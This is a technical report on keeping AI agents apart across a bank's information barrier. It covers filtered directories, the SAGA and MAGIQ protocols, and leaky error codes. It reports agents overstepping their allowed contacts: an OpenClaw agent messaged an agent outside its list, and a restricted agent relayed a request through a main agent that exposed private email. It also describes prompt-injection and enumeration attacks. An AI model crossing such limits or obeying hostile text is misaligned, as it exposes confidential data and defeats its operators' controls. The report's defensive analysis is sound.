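Without the publisher's list, Alice would see the salary calculator, and the HR team would have to ask an administrator to edit the engineers' scope to hide it from her. The publisher's list can only narrow what an administrator has allowed, so if the HR team added Carol's group by mistake, she still would not see the calculator.

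A scope of "all" has the same weakness as a blocklist, because it includes every agent that anyone adds later. If the HR team published the calculator as public, Alice would see it immediately. The bank should give each side a scope that lists its agents by name, so a new advisory agent stays hidden from the trading side even if its publisher forgets to restrict it.

If askers have to pass both checks, a publisher's list can further limit what a group with a narrow scope can find. According to the documentation, the list has no effect for such groups. That is true of Carol, whose scope already leaves out the calculator, but not of every such group. Suppose the advisory scope names all four advisory agents and the two shared ones, but the publisher of norvik-bid-model restricts it to the deal team. An advisory agent outside that team would pass the scope check but fail the publisher's. The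 bank could therefore use scopes for the barrier between its two sides, and publishers' lists to protect individual deals within the advisory side.

A publisher can also make an agent "private", which only its owner can see, or "unlisted", which only users with its direct address can see. Those users still need the right scope, which is safer than relying on the address alone. The scopes also separate permission to list agents from permission to retrieve a particular one, as AWS's registry does. If an administrator restricted listing but left retrieval at "all", a trading agent could probably fetch norvik-bid-model by name.

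The examples all concern people. An agent that searches with its own account sees whatever its groups allow, but one that uses an employee's account sees what that employee can see. If a senior manager above the wall lets a trading agent use their account, the agent will see everything the manager can, even though both filters are working correctly.

### Dividing the records among directories

A directory that holds every record can reveal all of them if its filter fails or an attacker takes it over. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that spreads this risk across many directories, which different organisations may run. The project has a prototype and a public pilot.

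In OpenAgenet, a central service called the Root accepts and signs each agent's record. The directories, which Xu calls discovery nodes, answer searches. Each node has authority over certain domains, such as manufacturing or medicine, and each record lists the domains it belongs to. A record should go only to nodes whose authority covers its domains, so most of the filtering happens before anyone searches. A node may use any search method, but Xu requires the search and ranking to work inside the authorised set of records. Tags and AI-based matching can help find a record in that set but can't bring in one from outside.

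The bank could run an advisory node and a trading node. On a literal reading of Xu's rule, a node receives a record only if its authority covers all of the record's domains. If the bank listed both advisory and trading as domains of the translation agent, neither node would receive that agent's record. The bank would do better to create a third domain for shared agents and give both nodes authority over it. The advisory node would then hold 6 records and the trading node 8, and an attacker who took over the trading node would find no advisory records there.

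Authority over a parent domain includes the domains below it, so a node with authority over the whole bank would receive both sides' records. An administrator can't grant authority over the parent and exclude one child. An empty list of domains means no authority, and a special symbol means authority over everything. This avoids the programming mistake of treating an empty allowlist as permission for everybody.

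The domain rules determine which node may show a record, but not which agents may query that node. If trading agents can query the advisory node, dividing the records between nodes does not hide the advisory records from them. The bank would still have to authenticate each querying agent and give each side access only to its own node.

It is also unclear how far the system keeps records away from nodes that shouldn't have them. Xu writes that a node "does not expose every package it can fetch", which suggests that some nodes can obtain records they aren't allowed to show. The paper also treats agents' identity documents and signed records as public. OpenAgenet seems better at stopping a directory from advertising agents outside its field than at keeping an agent's existence secret.

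### Checking the target instead of the asker

Many proposed directories are designed mainly to protect whoever is searching from impostors. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called ATI, which is structured like the system that translates internet domain names into addresses. A central root keeps a list of trusted registries, the registries publish agents' records, and resolvers copy those records and answer searches.

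An ATI resolver first finds all the agents that match a query. It then removes any whose registration has expired or been revoked, any from an untrusted registry, and any that don't support the required level of authentication. The asker checks the remaining agents' certificates before connecting. Askers with more at stake can demand stronger proof, so the same query may produce different results depending on how much proof the asker wants, but not on what it is entitled to know.

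In the bank, norvik-bid-model would pass all of these checks because it is a real agent with a current registration and valid certificates. A trading agent that searched for shipping expertise would therefore find it. These checks can't replace a barrier, but the bank needs them too, since an impostor could otherwise register as a translation agent and collect confidential contracts.

Filtering after matching does less harm in ATI than it would in the bank's directory, because the agents it removes are expired or untrusted rather than secret. Zhang and colleagues report that a search in ATI took 25 milliseconds on average and that the prototype handled more than 29,000 searches a second. The search procedure they describe doesn't check the asker's permission, so these figures don't include the time such a check would take. Zhang and colleagues leave privacy-preserving discovery to future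 work.

The public MCP Registry, a separate project from the MCP Gateway Registry, lists tool servers for AI applications. It also checks publishers but not readers. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) reports that publishers must log in through GitHub and, for some names, prove that they control a web domain, while anyone can read the entries without authenticating. This is sensible because the registry is a catalogue of public software.

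Singh and colleagues say that a registry should not leak sensitive information about agents' capabilities or about relationships between organisations. But they compare registries on security, authentication, scalability and maintenance, and their definition of security covers forged or altered records but not unwanted readers. A directory could therefore score well on all four criteria while showing every agent to everybody. A bank that uses such a comparison to choose a directory should also ask whether the directory limits results according to who is searching.

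### Cards with withheld fields

A directory can give a stranger a shorter card by deleting some of its fields. But if the directory has signed the card to prove the card is genuine, deleting a field invalidates the signature. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, proposes avoiding this with a signed card that contains a fingerprint of each sensitive field instead of the field itself.

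To make the fingerprint, the directory combines the field's name and contents with a random value, called a salt, and applies a hash function, which produces a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. An agent that wants to reveal its skills sends the card with the skills and their salt. The recipient repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the fingerprint in the signed card. Someone who receives only the card learns that there is a hidden field but not what it contains. Without the salt, a trading agent could test a guess such as "values shipping companies" by calculating its fingerprint and seeing whether it matched.

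An agent can withhold its skills, technical capabilities, login methods, operator and additional addresses, but its card always shows its identifier, name and description. The scheme therefore can't hide norvik-bid-model, because the name itself is the secret. The bank would have to use a code name and a vague description, and even then the trading side would learn that another advisory agent existed.

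The draft also overstates its privacy protections. It says that nobody can link the cards an agent shows in different settings, because each card has different salts. But every card discloses the agent's identifier, which the draft requires to stay the same whenever the directory issues a new card. Two recipients could therefore compare identifiers and see that they had dealt with the same agent.

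The draft describes four settings that determine what an asker sees: public, internal, diagnostic and federation (for partner organisations). According to one table, the public should see only the names of an agent's skills. But in the worked example, a single fingerprint covers the whole list of skills, including descriptions and sample requests, so an agent can reveal either all of the list or none of it. The directory could avoid this by issuing several versions of the card. The sample search requests also let the asker name the setting it wants. A directory would have to check this against the asker's credential, or a trading agent could ask for the internal version.

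These problems may no longer matter much, because the draft is out of date. Nandakumar and Jennings, both at Cisco, wrote it, and it expired in September 2026. The IETF's tracker lists it as replaced by a new draft, draft-nandakumar-agent-sd-card. Neither the old draft's publication nor its replacement means that the IETF has endorsed the idea.

### Hiding agents from peers and from administrators

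The bank wants to hide norvik-bid-model from the trading agents, but at least one administrator should be able to see it. Otherwise, nobody could block it after an attack or notice that it was still running after the deal had ended. An inventory is particularly useful for finding agents that someone set up without approval. Semperis notes that Agent 365 can list agents that have no Entra identity, which an administrator would miss by looking only at Entra's list of agent identities.

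A complete inventory of agents can reveal secrets. In Agent 365, the "AI Reader" role lets people see all the organisation's agents, and Microsoft intends it for those who need this visibility for monitoring or reporting. At the bank, anyone with the role could read the name norvik-bid-model. They would in effect be above the wall, so the bank should keep the role to a few people and monitor their trading, as it does with compliance staff. It should also make sure that no ordinary agent has the role or can use the account of someone who does.

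The bank could reduce the risk by dividing the information among administrators. The staff who keep the agents running need an identifier for each agent, an owner to call, and a way to switch the agent off. They rarely need to know which company the agent is valuing, so compliance could keep the full descriptions in a separate record.

Administrators may see fewer agents than they expect in a system with several filters. According to the MCP Gateway Registry's documentation, administrators can see all agents because their scope is "all". But Alice's scope is also "all", and she can't see the salary calculator. If the publisher's list also applies to administrators, those outside the HR group won't see the calculator either. The bank should test this with a restricted agent before treating an administrator's view as a complete inventory.

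## What stops an agent from contacting one it already knows about?

A filtered directory can keep a trading agent from finding norvik-bid-model there, but the agent may learn the name in other ways. It may read the name in a forwarded document, remember it from a task it did before the bank put up the barrier, or guess it. A person can also supply it. In Claude Code, for example, a user can mention another session by name in a prompt, and according to Anthropic, Claude can then message that session without listing the sessions first. So the bank also needs a check on the message itself.

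### Four places to check a message

The bank could put the rule in the sender's instructions, in a gateway that delivers messages, in the network, or in the receiving agent.

| Where the check happens | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's instructions | Contacts that the model recognises as forbidden | Hostile text, or a mistake by the model |
| Gateway | Messages that go through it | Messages by another route, or a tool that the rule doesn't cover |
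| Network | Connections between machines | Messages between agents on one machine, and relays through permitted machines |
| Receiving agent | Messages from any sender it can identify | A sender with stolen keys |

Instructions are the easiest barrier to write and the least reliable. A gateway checks the sender and target against the policy before it delivers anything, so the model's reasoning doesn't affect whether a message gets through. But the gateway protects the bank only if agents have no other way to communicate. A trading agent that can make ordinary web requests could send an A2A message straight to norvik-bid-model's address.

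A firewall can close that route by blocking connections from the trading side's machines to the advisory side's. But it only filters traffic between machines, so it can't block messages among the 12 agents if they all run on one server.

The receiving agent can make the last check on a message, and this is the only check that works whatever route the message took. Ordinary code has to check the message before the model reads it, since the text might otherwise persuade the model to accept it. The bank should combine the receiver's check with a gateway or a firewall, because a programmer may get the check wrong in one of the 12 agents.

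### The OpenClaw case

Wu Long, in *Your Agent Called the Wrong Agent — On Purpose*, describes a failure that a user reported to OpenClaw as issue 63351. The user ran 13 agents in two teams. One of them, vox, had an "allowAgents" list that contained sensei, maestro and vigil, but not the agent wattson. While vox was working through bug reports about a product also named Wattson, its model, Gemini 3 Pro, mistook the product's name for the agent it should message. The message to wattson went through without an error or a warning.

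Nobody had attacked the system or told vox to contact wattson. A filtered directory would not have prevented this kind of over-helpful contact, because wattson's name was in the text vox was reading.

Vox's allowAgents list may never have applied to messages. OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes allowAgents as a list of the agents that another agent may start as sub-agents, which are helpers for a single job. Vox used a different tool, which messages an existing session and is governed by a separate setting, "agentToAgent". If the software worked the same way at the time, this is a simpler explanation than Wu Long's conclusion that the gateway ignored the list.

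Wu Long's account doesn't confirm this cause or mention a fix. The settings were still separate in September 2026, so an administrator who filled in only allowAgents would not have restricted messages. The workaround in Wu Long's account was a blocklist in the agent's prompt, which again works only if the model obeys it.

The agentToAgent setting can't specify which agents may contact which others, because it holds a single list that must include both the sender and the target. If the bank listed all 12 agents, all 132 pairs would be open. If it listed only the six trading agents and the two shared ones, 56 of the 84 permitted pairs would work, but the advisory agents couldn't contact anyone, including one another. The bank would do better to run one gateway for each side, with a copy of each shared agent on both.

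An empty list in this setting lets every agent contact every other. OpenClaw removes an agent's name from the list when an administrator deletes that agent, so deleting the last listed agent removes the restriction. Even if an administrator turns off all contact between agents, a session can usually keep talking to the sub-agents it started, including those that run as a different agent. An administrator therefore has to restrict both settings.

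OpenClaw now lets a session reach every other session on the gateway by default. In June 2026, the documented default still let a session see only itself and the sub-agents it had started. An administrator who relied on the old default to keep sessions apart could lose that barrier by upgrading.

OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists flaws in other OpenClaw tools. OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) covers tools for listing, reading and messaging sessions, which in some shared systems had a wider reach than the operators intended. OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.22* (2026) describes a missing check that let some sub-agents message sessions outside their authorised scope. An administrator should test every tool that can send a message, since a rule may not apply to all of them.

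### How SAGA works

A receiving agent can check a message only if the sender supplies proof that the receiver can verify. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that issues this proof and limits how often an agent can use it. A central service, the Provider, keeps the register of agents and their contact policies, but the agents exchange messages directly.

To use SAGA, the bank's administrator registers with the Provider, which uses an outside identity service to confirm that the administrator is a real person. The administrator then creates several pairs of keys for each agent. The Provider receives the public half of each pair, and the agent keeps the private half. One pair secures the agent's connections. Another, the access-control key, identifies the agent when it asks for access to others. The rest are one-time keys, which the Provider gives to agents that want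 to contact this one. The administrator also signs the agent's address and public keys, so other agents can detect whether someone has replaced them.

An agent's identifier combines its owner's email address with a name that the owner chooses. The contact policy is an allowlist of patterns for these identifiers, and it sets how many one-time keys go with each pattern. For example, norvik-bid-model's policy could give 20 keys to each advisory agent, 50 to compliance and 5 to translation. If several patterns match a sender, the most specific one applies, and if none matches, the Provider refuses the request.

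One of the paper's examples uses an allowlist wildcard to admit any agent named "email_agent" from a particular company. Owners choose their agents' names, so somebody has to check them, as with any wildcard on an allowlist.

Suppose translation wants to ask norvik-bid-model about a contract. SAGA takes six steps:

1. Translation asks the Provider for access to norvik-bid-model. The Provider checks the contact policy and how many keys translation has left. It then sends the agent's address, its public keys and one one-time key, and lowers translation's count by one.
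2. Translation checks the signatures and opens an encrypted connection. Each agent checks the other's certificate.
3. Translation sends the one-time key and its own registration, which the Provider has signed.
4. The two agents calculate a secret that only they share.
5. norvik-bid-model creates an access token, which contains translation's access-control key, an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. It encrypts the token with the shared secret and sends it.
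6. Translation attaches the token to each request. norvik-bid-model checks whom it issued the token to, whether it has expired, and how many requests translation has made.

The shared secret in step 4 comes from Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In its basic form, everyone knows a large prime number p and a base g. The one-time key has a private number x and a public value gˣ mod p, the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. Translation's access-control key has a private number y and a public value gʸ mod p. norvik-bid-model raises translation's public value to the power x, and translation raises the one-time key's public value to the power y. Both get gˣʸ mod p. An eavesdropper who has only the two public values can't feasibly calculate this shared secret.

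A trading agent that has learned norvik-bid-model's address can get only as far as step 2. Its genuine certificate lets it open a connection, but it has no one-time key or token, so norvik-bid-model ends the session.

The limits multiply, so if translation has 5 keys and each token allows 10 requests, it can make at most 50 requests before the administrator has to renew its allowance.

### What happens when the bank blocks an agent

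To block translation, the owner of norvik-bid-model gives it a budget of −1 in the contact policy, and the Provider stops issuing keys to it. The paper is inconsistent about whether blocking also disables tokens that translation already holds. It claims in its security analysis that a token stops working when the victim removes its holder from the contact list, but in its attack tests it claims only that blocking prevents the attacker from getting new keys. The protocol's steps suggest that existing tokens keep working, because the receiver checks the holder, the time and the count without consulting the Provider again.

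If an attacker took over the translation agent while it held one 10-request token for each of the 11 other agents, it could still make up to 110 requests after the block. The bank should have its receiving agents delete the tokens they store for a blocked agent, and should give tokens short lifetimes in case a receiving agent fails to delete them.

In Syros and colleagues' design, the Provider hands out keys one at a time to limit the damage from a compromised agent. But the Provider doesn't see how many requests an agent has made with its last token, so the agent can apparently ask for more keys immediately and build up a stock of them.

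The one-time keys also seem transferable. The owner's signature on a key names the agent it gives access to, not the agent that requested it, and the published steps don't require the receiver to check who requested it. So Translation could give its key for norvik-bid-model to a trading agent, which could present the key with its own valid registration and receive its own token. The receiver could prevent this by doing its own check of the sender against the contact policy.

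### SAGA's tests and overhead

Syros and colleagues tried eight attacks on a working version of SAGA, and seven failed. In those seven, the attacker had no valid certificate, had no key or token, used an expired token, used another agent's registration or token, asked for a contact that the policy forbade, or tried to register copies of itself without a human. In the eighth, a malicious agent used its own valid token, and SAGA could only limit how many requests it made and for how long.

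The tests are good evidence that the software follows the design, but they don't cover every weakness in it. None checks whether a one-time key can be transferred. An attacker can't use a stolen token without the agent's private keys, but one who steals both can do whatever the agent could.

Syros and colleagues estimated the added delay for three tasks, with the two agents in Asia and Europe and the Provider in the western United States. The delay was small compared with the time the models took.

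| Task | Model | Time without SAGA | Added by SAGA | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a meeting | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.8 s | 0.165 s | 0.3% |
| Submit expenses | GPT-4.1 | 28.2 s | 0.165 s | 0.6% |
| Write a blog post | Qwen-2.5 | 364.9 s | 0.165 s | 0.05% |

A faster model would raise the percentages. The delay also depends on how often an agent needs a new token. For m requests, the added time is (R + t) × m/Q, with m/Q rounded up to a whole number. R is the round-trip time to the Provider, t is the time for the cryptography (7 milliseconds), and Q is the number of requests each token allows. The 0.165 seconds seems to be the time added by one token, which allowed 10 requests. At the same distance, 100 requests would add 1.65 seconds with those tokens, or 16.5 seconds if every request needed a new one. Either delay would be acceptable for most of the bank's work, so the bank can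 keep the quotas low.

### Trusting the Provider

SAGA depends heavily on the Provider. Syros and colleagues assume that it enforces the contact policies correctly, that nobody tampers with its registers, and that attackers don't obtain users' login details. A dishonest Provider could give a trading agent a key for norvik-bid-model, and the receiving agent would have no policy of its own to check.

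The design accounts for a Provider that is "honest-but-curious", meaning it follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles. The messages don't pass through the Provider, so it can't read them. But its logs show that norvik-bid-model exists and which agents ask to contact it, so anyone who can read those logs is above the wall.

SAGA also relies on the Provider to prevent one attacker from posing as many agents. According to the paper, the Provider does this by registering each agent under a unique identity, but one person can still own many agents. The Provider counts keys separately for each pair of agents, so if a rule gives 25 keys to each agent from a company, one employee with 10 agents could collect 250. This could use up the receiver's whole batch of keys and leave none for the agents that need to reach it.

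### What MAGIQ adds

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) addresses several of these weaknesses. Two of SAGA's four designers also worked on it. Before one agent can contact another, the Provider checks the sender's policy, which lists the agents it may contact, and the receiver's policy, which lists the agents it may answer. SAGA checks only the receiver's policy.

Under SAGA, the owner of norvik-bid-model can stop trading agents from contacting it, but if a trading agent's policy is too permissive, norvik-bid-model can still contact that agent and mention the bid. Under MAGIQ, the owner, who is on the advisory side, can forbid norvik-bid-model from contacting the trading agent.

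MAGIQ's Provider also signs an authorisation that names both agents and includes the sender's key. This should prevent a translation agent from passing its authorisation to a trading agent, since the trading agent couldn't sign messages with the translation agent's key.

MAGIQ groups messages into sessions between two agents. A policy can limit the number of sessions, the number of messages each agent may send in a session, and how long an agent may stay active. When the two agents' policies differ, the lower message limit always applies. If translation's policy allows 20 messages and norvik-bid-model's allows 12, each can send 12. The shorter time limit applies if both agents are honest, but a dishonest agent can ignore its own clock, so only the honest agent's time limit is certain to hold.

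The receiver can verify the message limit with a hash chain, in which each message uses up one value. Suppose translation may send three messages. It starts with a secret value s₀ and applies a hash function, H, three times, so that s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁) and s₃ = H(s₂). Translation's owner signs s₃ and the number 3. Translation's first message reveals s₂, its second reveals s₁, and its third reveals s₀. Each time, the receiver applies H to the revealed value and checks that the result matches the value it already has. Nobody can feasibly run H backwards, so translation can produce s₂ only because it started from s₀, and after three messages it has no earlier value to reveal with a fourth. The real calculation also includes the session and the receiver's identifier, which stops translation from using the same chain elsewhere.

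An agent that coordinates several others can have a limit on the total number of messages it sends them. If the limit is 60 messages to five agents, it builds five chains of 12. MAGIQ combines the ends of the chains in a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces many values to one hash, so the agent's owner signs that hash instead of signing all five chains. Each receiving agent can check that its chain is included in the tree.

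After a session's opening exchange, each message needs little more than a few fast hash calculations. Opening a session takes more computation because each owner's software has to sign a new chain. Avizheh and colleagues measured the overhead and call it practical in comparison with SAGA's.

MAGIQ also replaces SAGA's cryptography with methods that should resist quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST has proposed deprecating the older methods, including Diffie–Hellman, by 2030 and withdrawing them by 2035. A bank therefore has a good reason to choose MAGIQ for a system it expects to keep for ten years, but the newer cryptography makes little difference to controlling access during a bid that will be public in 40 days.

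Avizheh and colleagues prove MAGIQ secure, assuming that attackers take over agents only before those agents start communicating. Hostile text in a contract could take over the translation agent halfway through a session. The proof doesn't cover this case, but the message limits would still apply. Avizheh and colleagues also assume that the Provider follows the protocol, and they don't analyse what it could learn about the agents.

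Neither system checks the contents of messages. One permitted message is enough to reveal the Norvik bid, so message limits do little to protect a secret that short. They are more useful against floods of requests and the spread of false claims.

### When knowing the address is the permission

A system can also control contact by giving each agent a long random address and accepting messages from anyone who has that address, so it needs no list of permitted agents. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this kind of permission to a ticket, and programmers call it a capability. Sharing a document with "anyone with the link" works the same way.

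A long enough random address is impractical to guess. An address with 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and finding it at a billion guesses a second would take about 5 × 10²¹ years on average. An address with six random letters and digits has only about 2.2 billion possible values, so an attacker making just 1,000 guesses a second would find it in under two weeks on average.

The attraction is that finding an agent and being allowed to contact it become the same thing. The bank wouldn't have to keep a directory and a contact policy consistent, and vox couldn't have made its mistake, because "Wattson" would not have been an address. Delegation is also easy. If a colleague needs norvik-bid-model for one task, another advisory agent can pass on an address that expires when the task ends.

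But an agent is bad at keeping an address secret. When it uses one, the address usually enters the model's context, the text the model works from. The system may then save it in a transcript, a log, a summary or a shared memory. If each of the five agents in norvik-bid-model's permitted set keeps the address in its context, its transcript and a log, there are 15 copies, and anyone who can read one can contact norvik-bid-model. Hostile text can also include instructions for an agent to repeat any addresses it has.

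Masking secrets in transcripts helps only if the software detects them. In June 2026, OpenClaw removed text that looked like a credential when one session read another's history, but a random address may look like an ordinary web link and pass through such a filter.

Once an address has leaked, the receiver can't tell an intruder from a colleague. The only remedy is to replace the address and send the new one to everybody who should have it. The bank could give each sender a different address, so that it can cancel one without affecting the others and see which one leaked.

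*Agent-to-Agent Communications* describes one operator's ten agents on an OpenClaw gateway, including lobster-mail, which handles email. Only the main agent can list sessions, and the operator says this prevents an attacker who takes over another agent from discovering lobster-mail's session key, which serves as its address. But the account gives another agent's key as "agent:family-agent:main". If lobster-mail's key follows the same pattern, anyone who learns its name can guess the key.

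A safer design keeps the real address out of the model's context. The model writes a nickname such as "bid helper", which the software replaces with the address when it sends the message. The receiver can also require proof that the sender holds a particular private key, as SAGA does with its tokens. A copied address then doesn't work without the key, but the system is again checking the sender's identity.

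### Delegation across the barrier

A trading agent that can't contact norvik-bid-model directly can ask the translation agent to contact it instead. The trading agent may contact the translation agent, which may contact norvik-bid-model, so each message passes every check. Each of the bank's 48 forbidden pairs has two of these routes, one through each shared agent, for a total of 96. Programmers call this the confused deputy problem, because the agent in the middle uses its own permissions for an agent that lacks them.

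*Agent-to-Agent Communications* reports that in the ten-agent system, a restricted agent messaged the main agent, which fetched the owner's private email and exposed the contents to the restricted agent's session. The operator turned off messages between agents and later turned them back on with more controls. Restricted agents can no longer use the email tools and can run only the commands on a fixed list. Instructions forbid them to ask for private email and forbid the main agent to share it. The software labels every message between agents with the session that sent it, and the operator says agents can't forge the label.

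The email tools' restrictions and the command lists stop a restricted agent from reading the email directly, but in the incident the main agent read it, so the operator's claim that these measures block the original route seems wrong. The label shows the main agent who is asking, but only the model's instructions make it refuse. The operator accepts that a restricted agent might still persuade the main agent to share private data, and rates the risk as low.

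The operator's tests don't settle the question either. All eight passed, but in the three that asked for private email through the main agent, the restricted agent refused to send the request, so the main agent never had to decide. A better test would deliver the request to the main agent as if a restricted agent had sent it.

The bank could require the translation agent to act with the permissions of whoever asked. If a trading agent sends the request, the translation agent can then reach only what that trading agent could reach. For this to work, the request has to carry a record of every agent it has passed through. Those agents must not be able to alter the record, and norvik-bid-model has to check every agent listed in it. A label that names only the last sender isn't enough, because norvik-bid-model would see the translation agent's name and accept the request. SAGA has this limitation,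 since the receiver checks only the agent that contacts it. MAGIQ can attribute each message to its sender, so an auditor could trace a relay afterwards, but the Provider still authorises one pair of agents at a time.

A simpler solution for the translation agent is to never let it start a conversation. Under MAGIQ, its owner can leave the list of agents it may contact empty and still let it answer all 11 others. This removes 11 of the 84 permitted pairs and closes 48 of the 96 relay routes. The compliance agent can't work this way because it has to be able to contact both sides of the wall. It should instead treat any request to pass on a message as a request to cross the wall.

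Sub-agents can also carry requests across the barrier. If a trading agent can start a sub-agent that runs as an advisory agent, the sub-agent may get the advisory side's tools and contacts. The operator of the ten-agent system therefore forbids restricted agents from starting sub-agents. Under SAGA, an agent that copies itself without registering the copy gains no new contacts, because the copy has only the original's keys.

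## Should a lookup answer "not found" or "forbidden"?

When a directory or gateway turns an agent away, its response can leak the existence of a hidden agent. The usual mistake is to answer "not found" for absent agents and "forbidden" for hidden ones. Both answers are accurate, but "forbidden" reveals that the agent exists.

### Finding a takeover target in 200 guesses

Suppose the bank names its deal agents after the companies concerned, so norvik-bid-model becomes deal-norvik. A trading agent has read in a forwarded email that the bank is advising on a bid for one of 200 listed companies, and it has no reason to think any one of them is more likely than the others. It looks up deal-[company] for each company in turn.

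If the directory gives different answers for absent and hidden agents, 199 of the 200 names return "not found" and the takeover target returns "forbidden". An agent that tries the names in random order will find the target after about 100 lookups on average, which takes ten seconds at ten lookups a second. Failed lookups also narrow the search. After k of them, each remaining company has a 1/(200 − k) chance of being the target, which is 1 in 50 after 150 failures.

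If the directory gives the same answer for absent and hidden agents, the trading agent learns nothing. It gets 200 identical answers whichever company is the target, so the probability of seeing those answers is 1 in every case. By Bayes's rule, the chance that company i is the target is then

P(i | answers) = (1 × 1/200) ÷ (200 × 1 × 1/200) = 1/200,

which is what it was before the first lookup.

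Identical answers also hide whether there is a bid at all. If the answers differed, 200 replies of "not found" would suggest that a rumour of a bid was false, which is also useful to a trader.

The attack works because the names are easy to guess. A code name unrelated to the company would defeat this list, but a trader who overheard it could still look it up and confirm that it belonged to a live agent.

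### What HTTP permits

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages and most messages between agents, gives each kind of failure a number. In RFC 9110 (2022), the standard that defines these numbers, code 403 ("Forbidden") means the server understood the request but refuses to carry it out. Code 404 ("Not Found") means the server found nothing to return or "is not willing to disclose that one exists". The standard allows a server to answer 404 instead of 403 to hide a forbidden resource.

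*Handling forbidden restful requests* quotes older wording that already let a server answer 404 to withhold the reason for a refusal. RFC 9110 makes clear that the server may also hide the resource's existence.

But RFC 9110 doesn't require servers to hide anything, and programmers disagree about whether they should. API Handyman's *Choosing HTTP status codes Series* reports a Twitter poll in which 54% of respondents would return 403 when the requested item exists but belongs to somebody else, and 24% would return 404. A poll of one writer's followers is weak evidence about programmers generally, but it suggests that a bank can't assume its suppliers have chosen 404, the safer answer.

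A bank that chooses 404 should also return it for deleted agents. RFC 9110 recommends code 410 ("Gone") instead when a server knows that something has disappeared for good. But if the bank deleted deal-norvik after the bid and the directory then returned 410, a trading agent could tell that deal-norvik had once existed.

Caches, which store responses for reuse, may also keep a 404 ("not found") unless the server forbids it. Suppose compliance lets a trading agent cross the wall to help with the Norvik bid. If the agent's software has cached an earlier "not found", the agent may keep getting that answer even after it has permission. The directory should therefore tell caches not to store these responses.

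### A2A's two rules

A2A version 1.0 is stricter than HTTP. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that servers must not reveal the existence of resources that a client isn't authorised to access. It also says that a server must return a "not found" error when a resource doesn't exist or the client can't access it, and should not distinguish between the two. (In such specifications, "must" is a requirement, while "should" allows exceptions for good reason.)

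The same specification seems to contradict itself. Its rules on authorisation errors give 403 as an example code, and one of its example scenarios is a client trying to access a task created by another user. A programmer who followed that example literally would return 403 for another user's task and 404 for a task that doesn't exist, which is the leak that the other passages forbid.

The two passages are consistent if 403 applies to permissions the client lacks in general, or to resources it already knows about, and 404 applies to resources it may not know about.

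| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| The client may not cancel any tasks, and tries to cancel one | 403, whatever task it names |
| The client can see a colleague's task but may not cancel it | 403 |
| The task belongs to another user, and the client may not see it | 404 |
| The task doesn't exist | 404 |

On this reading, the example of another user's task describes the second row. A server could also avoid the leak by returning 403 for every task the client can't see, including tasks that don't exist, but that would break the rule that a missing resource must produce a "not found" error. If a programmer can't satisfy both passages, the ban on revealing existence should take precedence, because it is a requirement and the other passage is only an example.

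The server also has to check whether an agent may see a task before it checks whether the task is finished. A2A has a separate error for trying to cancel a task that has already finished. Suppose a trading agent tries to cancel a finished translation that the translation agent made for the advisory side. The server should return "not found", but if it first checks whether the task is finished, it returns "not cancelable", which confirms that the task exists.

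A2A requires the authorisation check to come before any database query that could leak a resource's existence, and AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* lists getting, cancelling and subscribing to a task among the operations that need it. This order is hard to follow literally, because a server usually has to look a task up to learn who owns it. A programmer can solve this with a query such as "task 123 among the tasks this client may see", which gives the same empty result whether task 123 is hidden or absent. This is the same principle as filtering a directory before matching.

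These rules cover the tasks and other resources that an agent holds. They don't cover how the bank's directory should respond to a lookup of a hidden agent's name, because A2A doesn't define directory lookups. A rule is more important for the directory. Few outsiders could exploit a leak about tasks, because a long random task identifier is nearly impossible to guess, but anyone with a list of companies can guess the name deal-norvik.

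### The missing rule in MCP Tasks

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is widely used to connect AI applications to tools. Its Tasks extension handles long jobs. A server starts the job and returns a task identifier, which the client uses to ask for the result.

*Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), which the security company Mindgard wrote shortly after MCP's revision of July 28, 2026, found that the extension defined no error for a task that exists but belongs to someone else. The closest error was −32602, for a task identifier that is invalid or doesn't exist. Mindgard argues that even a careful programmer must therefore either reveal that the task exists or say something false about the identifier.

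That goes too far. A server that returns −32602 both for missing tasks and for somebody else's tasks doesn't reveal which tasks exist, and Mindgard itself advises returning the same error for both. A separate error for somebody else's task would be worse, because it would confirm that the task exists. The specification could address the complaint about accuracy by defining −32602 to cover tasks the client can't access, much as RFC 9110 defines 404.

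Mindgard's other, more serious finding is that the published extension didn't require servers to check who was asking for a task. The proposal behind it, SEP-2663, contained this requirement and three other security rules, but the published text included only the other three, word for word. A server could therefore follow the specification and still let anyone with a task's identifier read its result, cancel it or send input to it, which for a bank would be much worse than revealing that the task exists.

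The extension's designers seem to have relied partly on clients being unable to list tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that listing had risked exposing tasks to unauthorised clients, and that the protocol no longer had sessions to limit what each client could list. According to the Model Context Protocol's copy of SEP-2663, some servers can't tie a task to an authorised client, and for them the identifier is "the only line of defense". In the terms used for agents, the designers removed discovery but still let anyone with an identifier look up a task.

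The identifier would then have to be very hard to guess, but Mindgard points out that the extension specifies "sufficient entropy" without giving a number. Some common types of identifier contain their creation time, which makes them easier to guess. The extension also lets a task last indefinitely, even after the credential used to create it is no longer valid.

The Model Context Protocol's Tasks specification requires a server that can handle a request only as a task to return error −32003 if the client hasn't declared support for the Tasks extension. Any client can declare support, so this check establishes only that the client's software can handle tasks.

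Mindgard reported the missing requirement to MCP's maintainers and thought the omission was probably an accident. On August 27, 2026, Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* still described the requirement as missing. The maintainers may add it at any time, but a bank shouldn't wait for them. It can require its own servers to check who owns each task and to return −32602 whenever the client can't access the task.

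### Why sameness matters more than the code

According to *The oracle problem*, GitHub's API returns 404 ("not found") instead of 403 ("forbidden") when someone without the right credentials requests a private resource, so the response doesn't confirm that a private software project exists.

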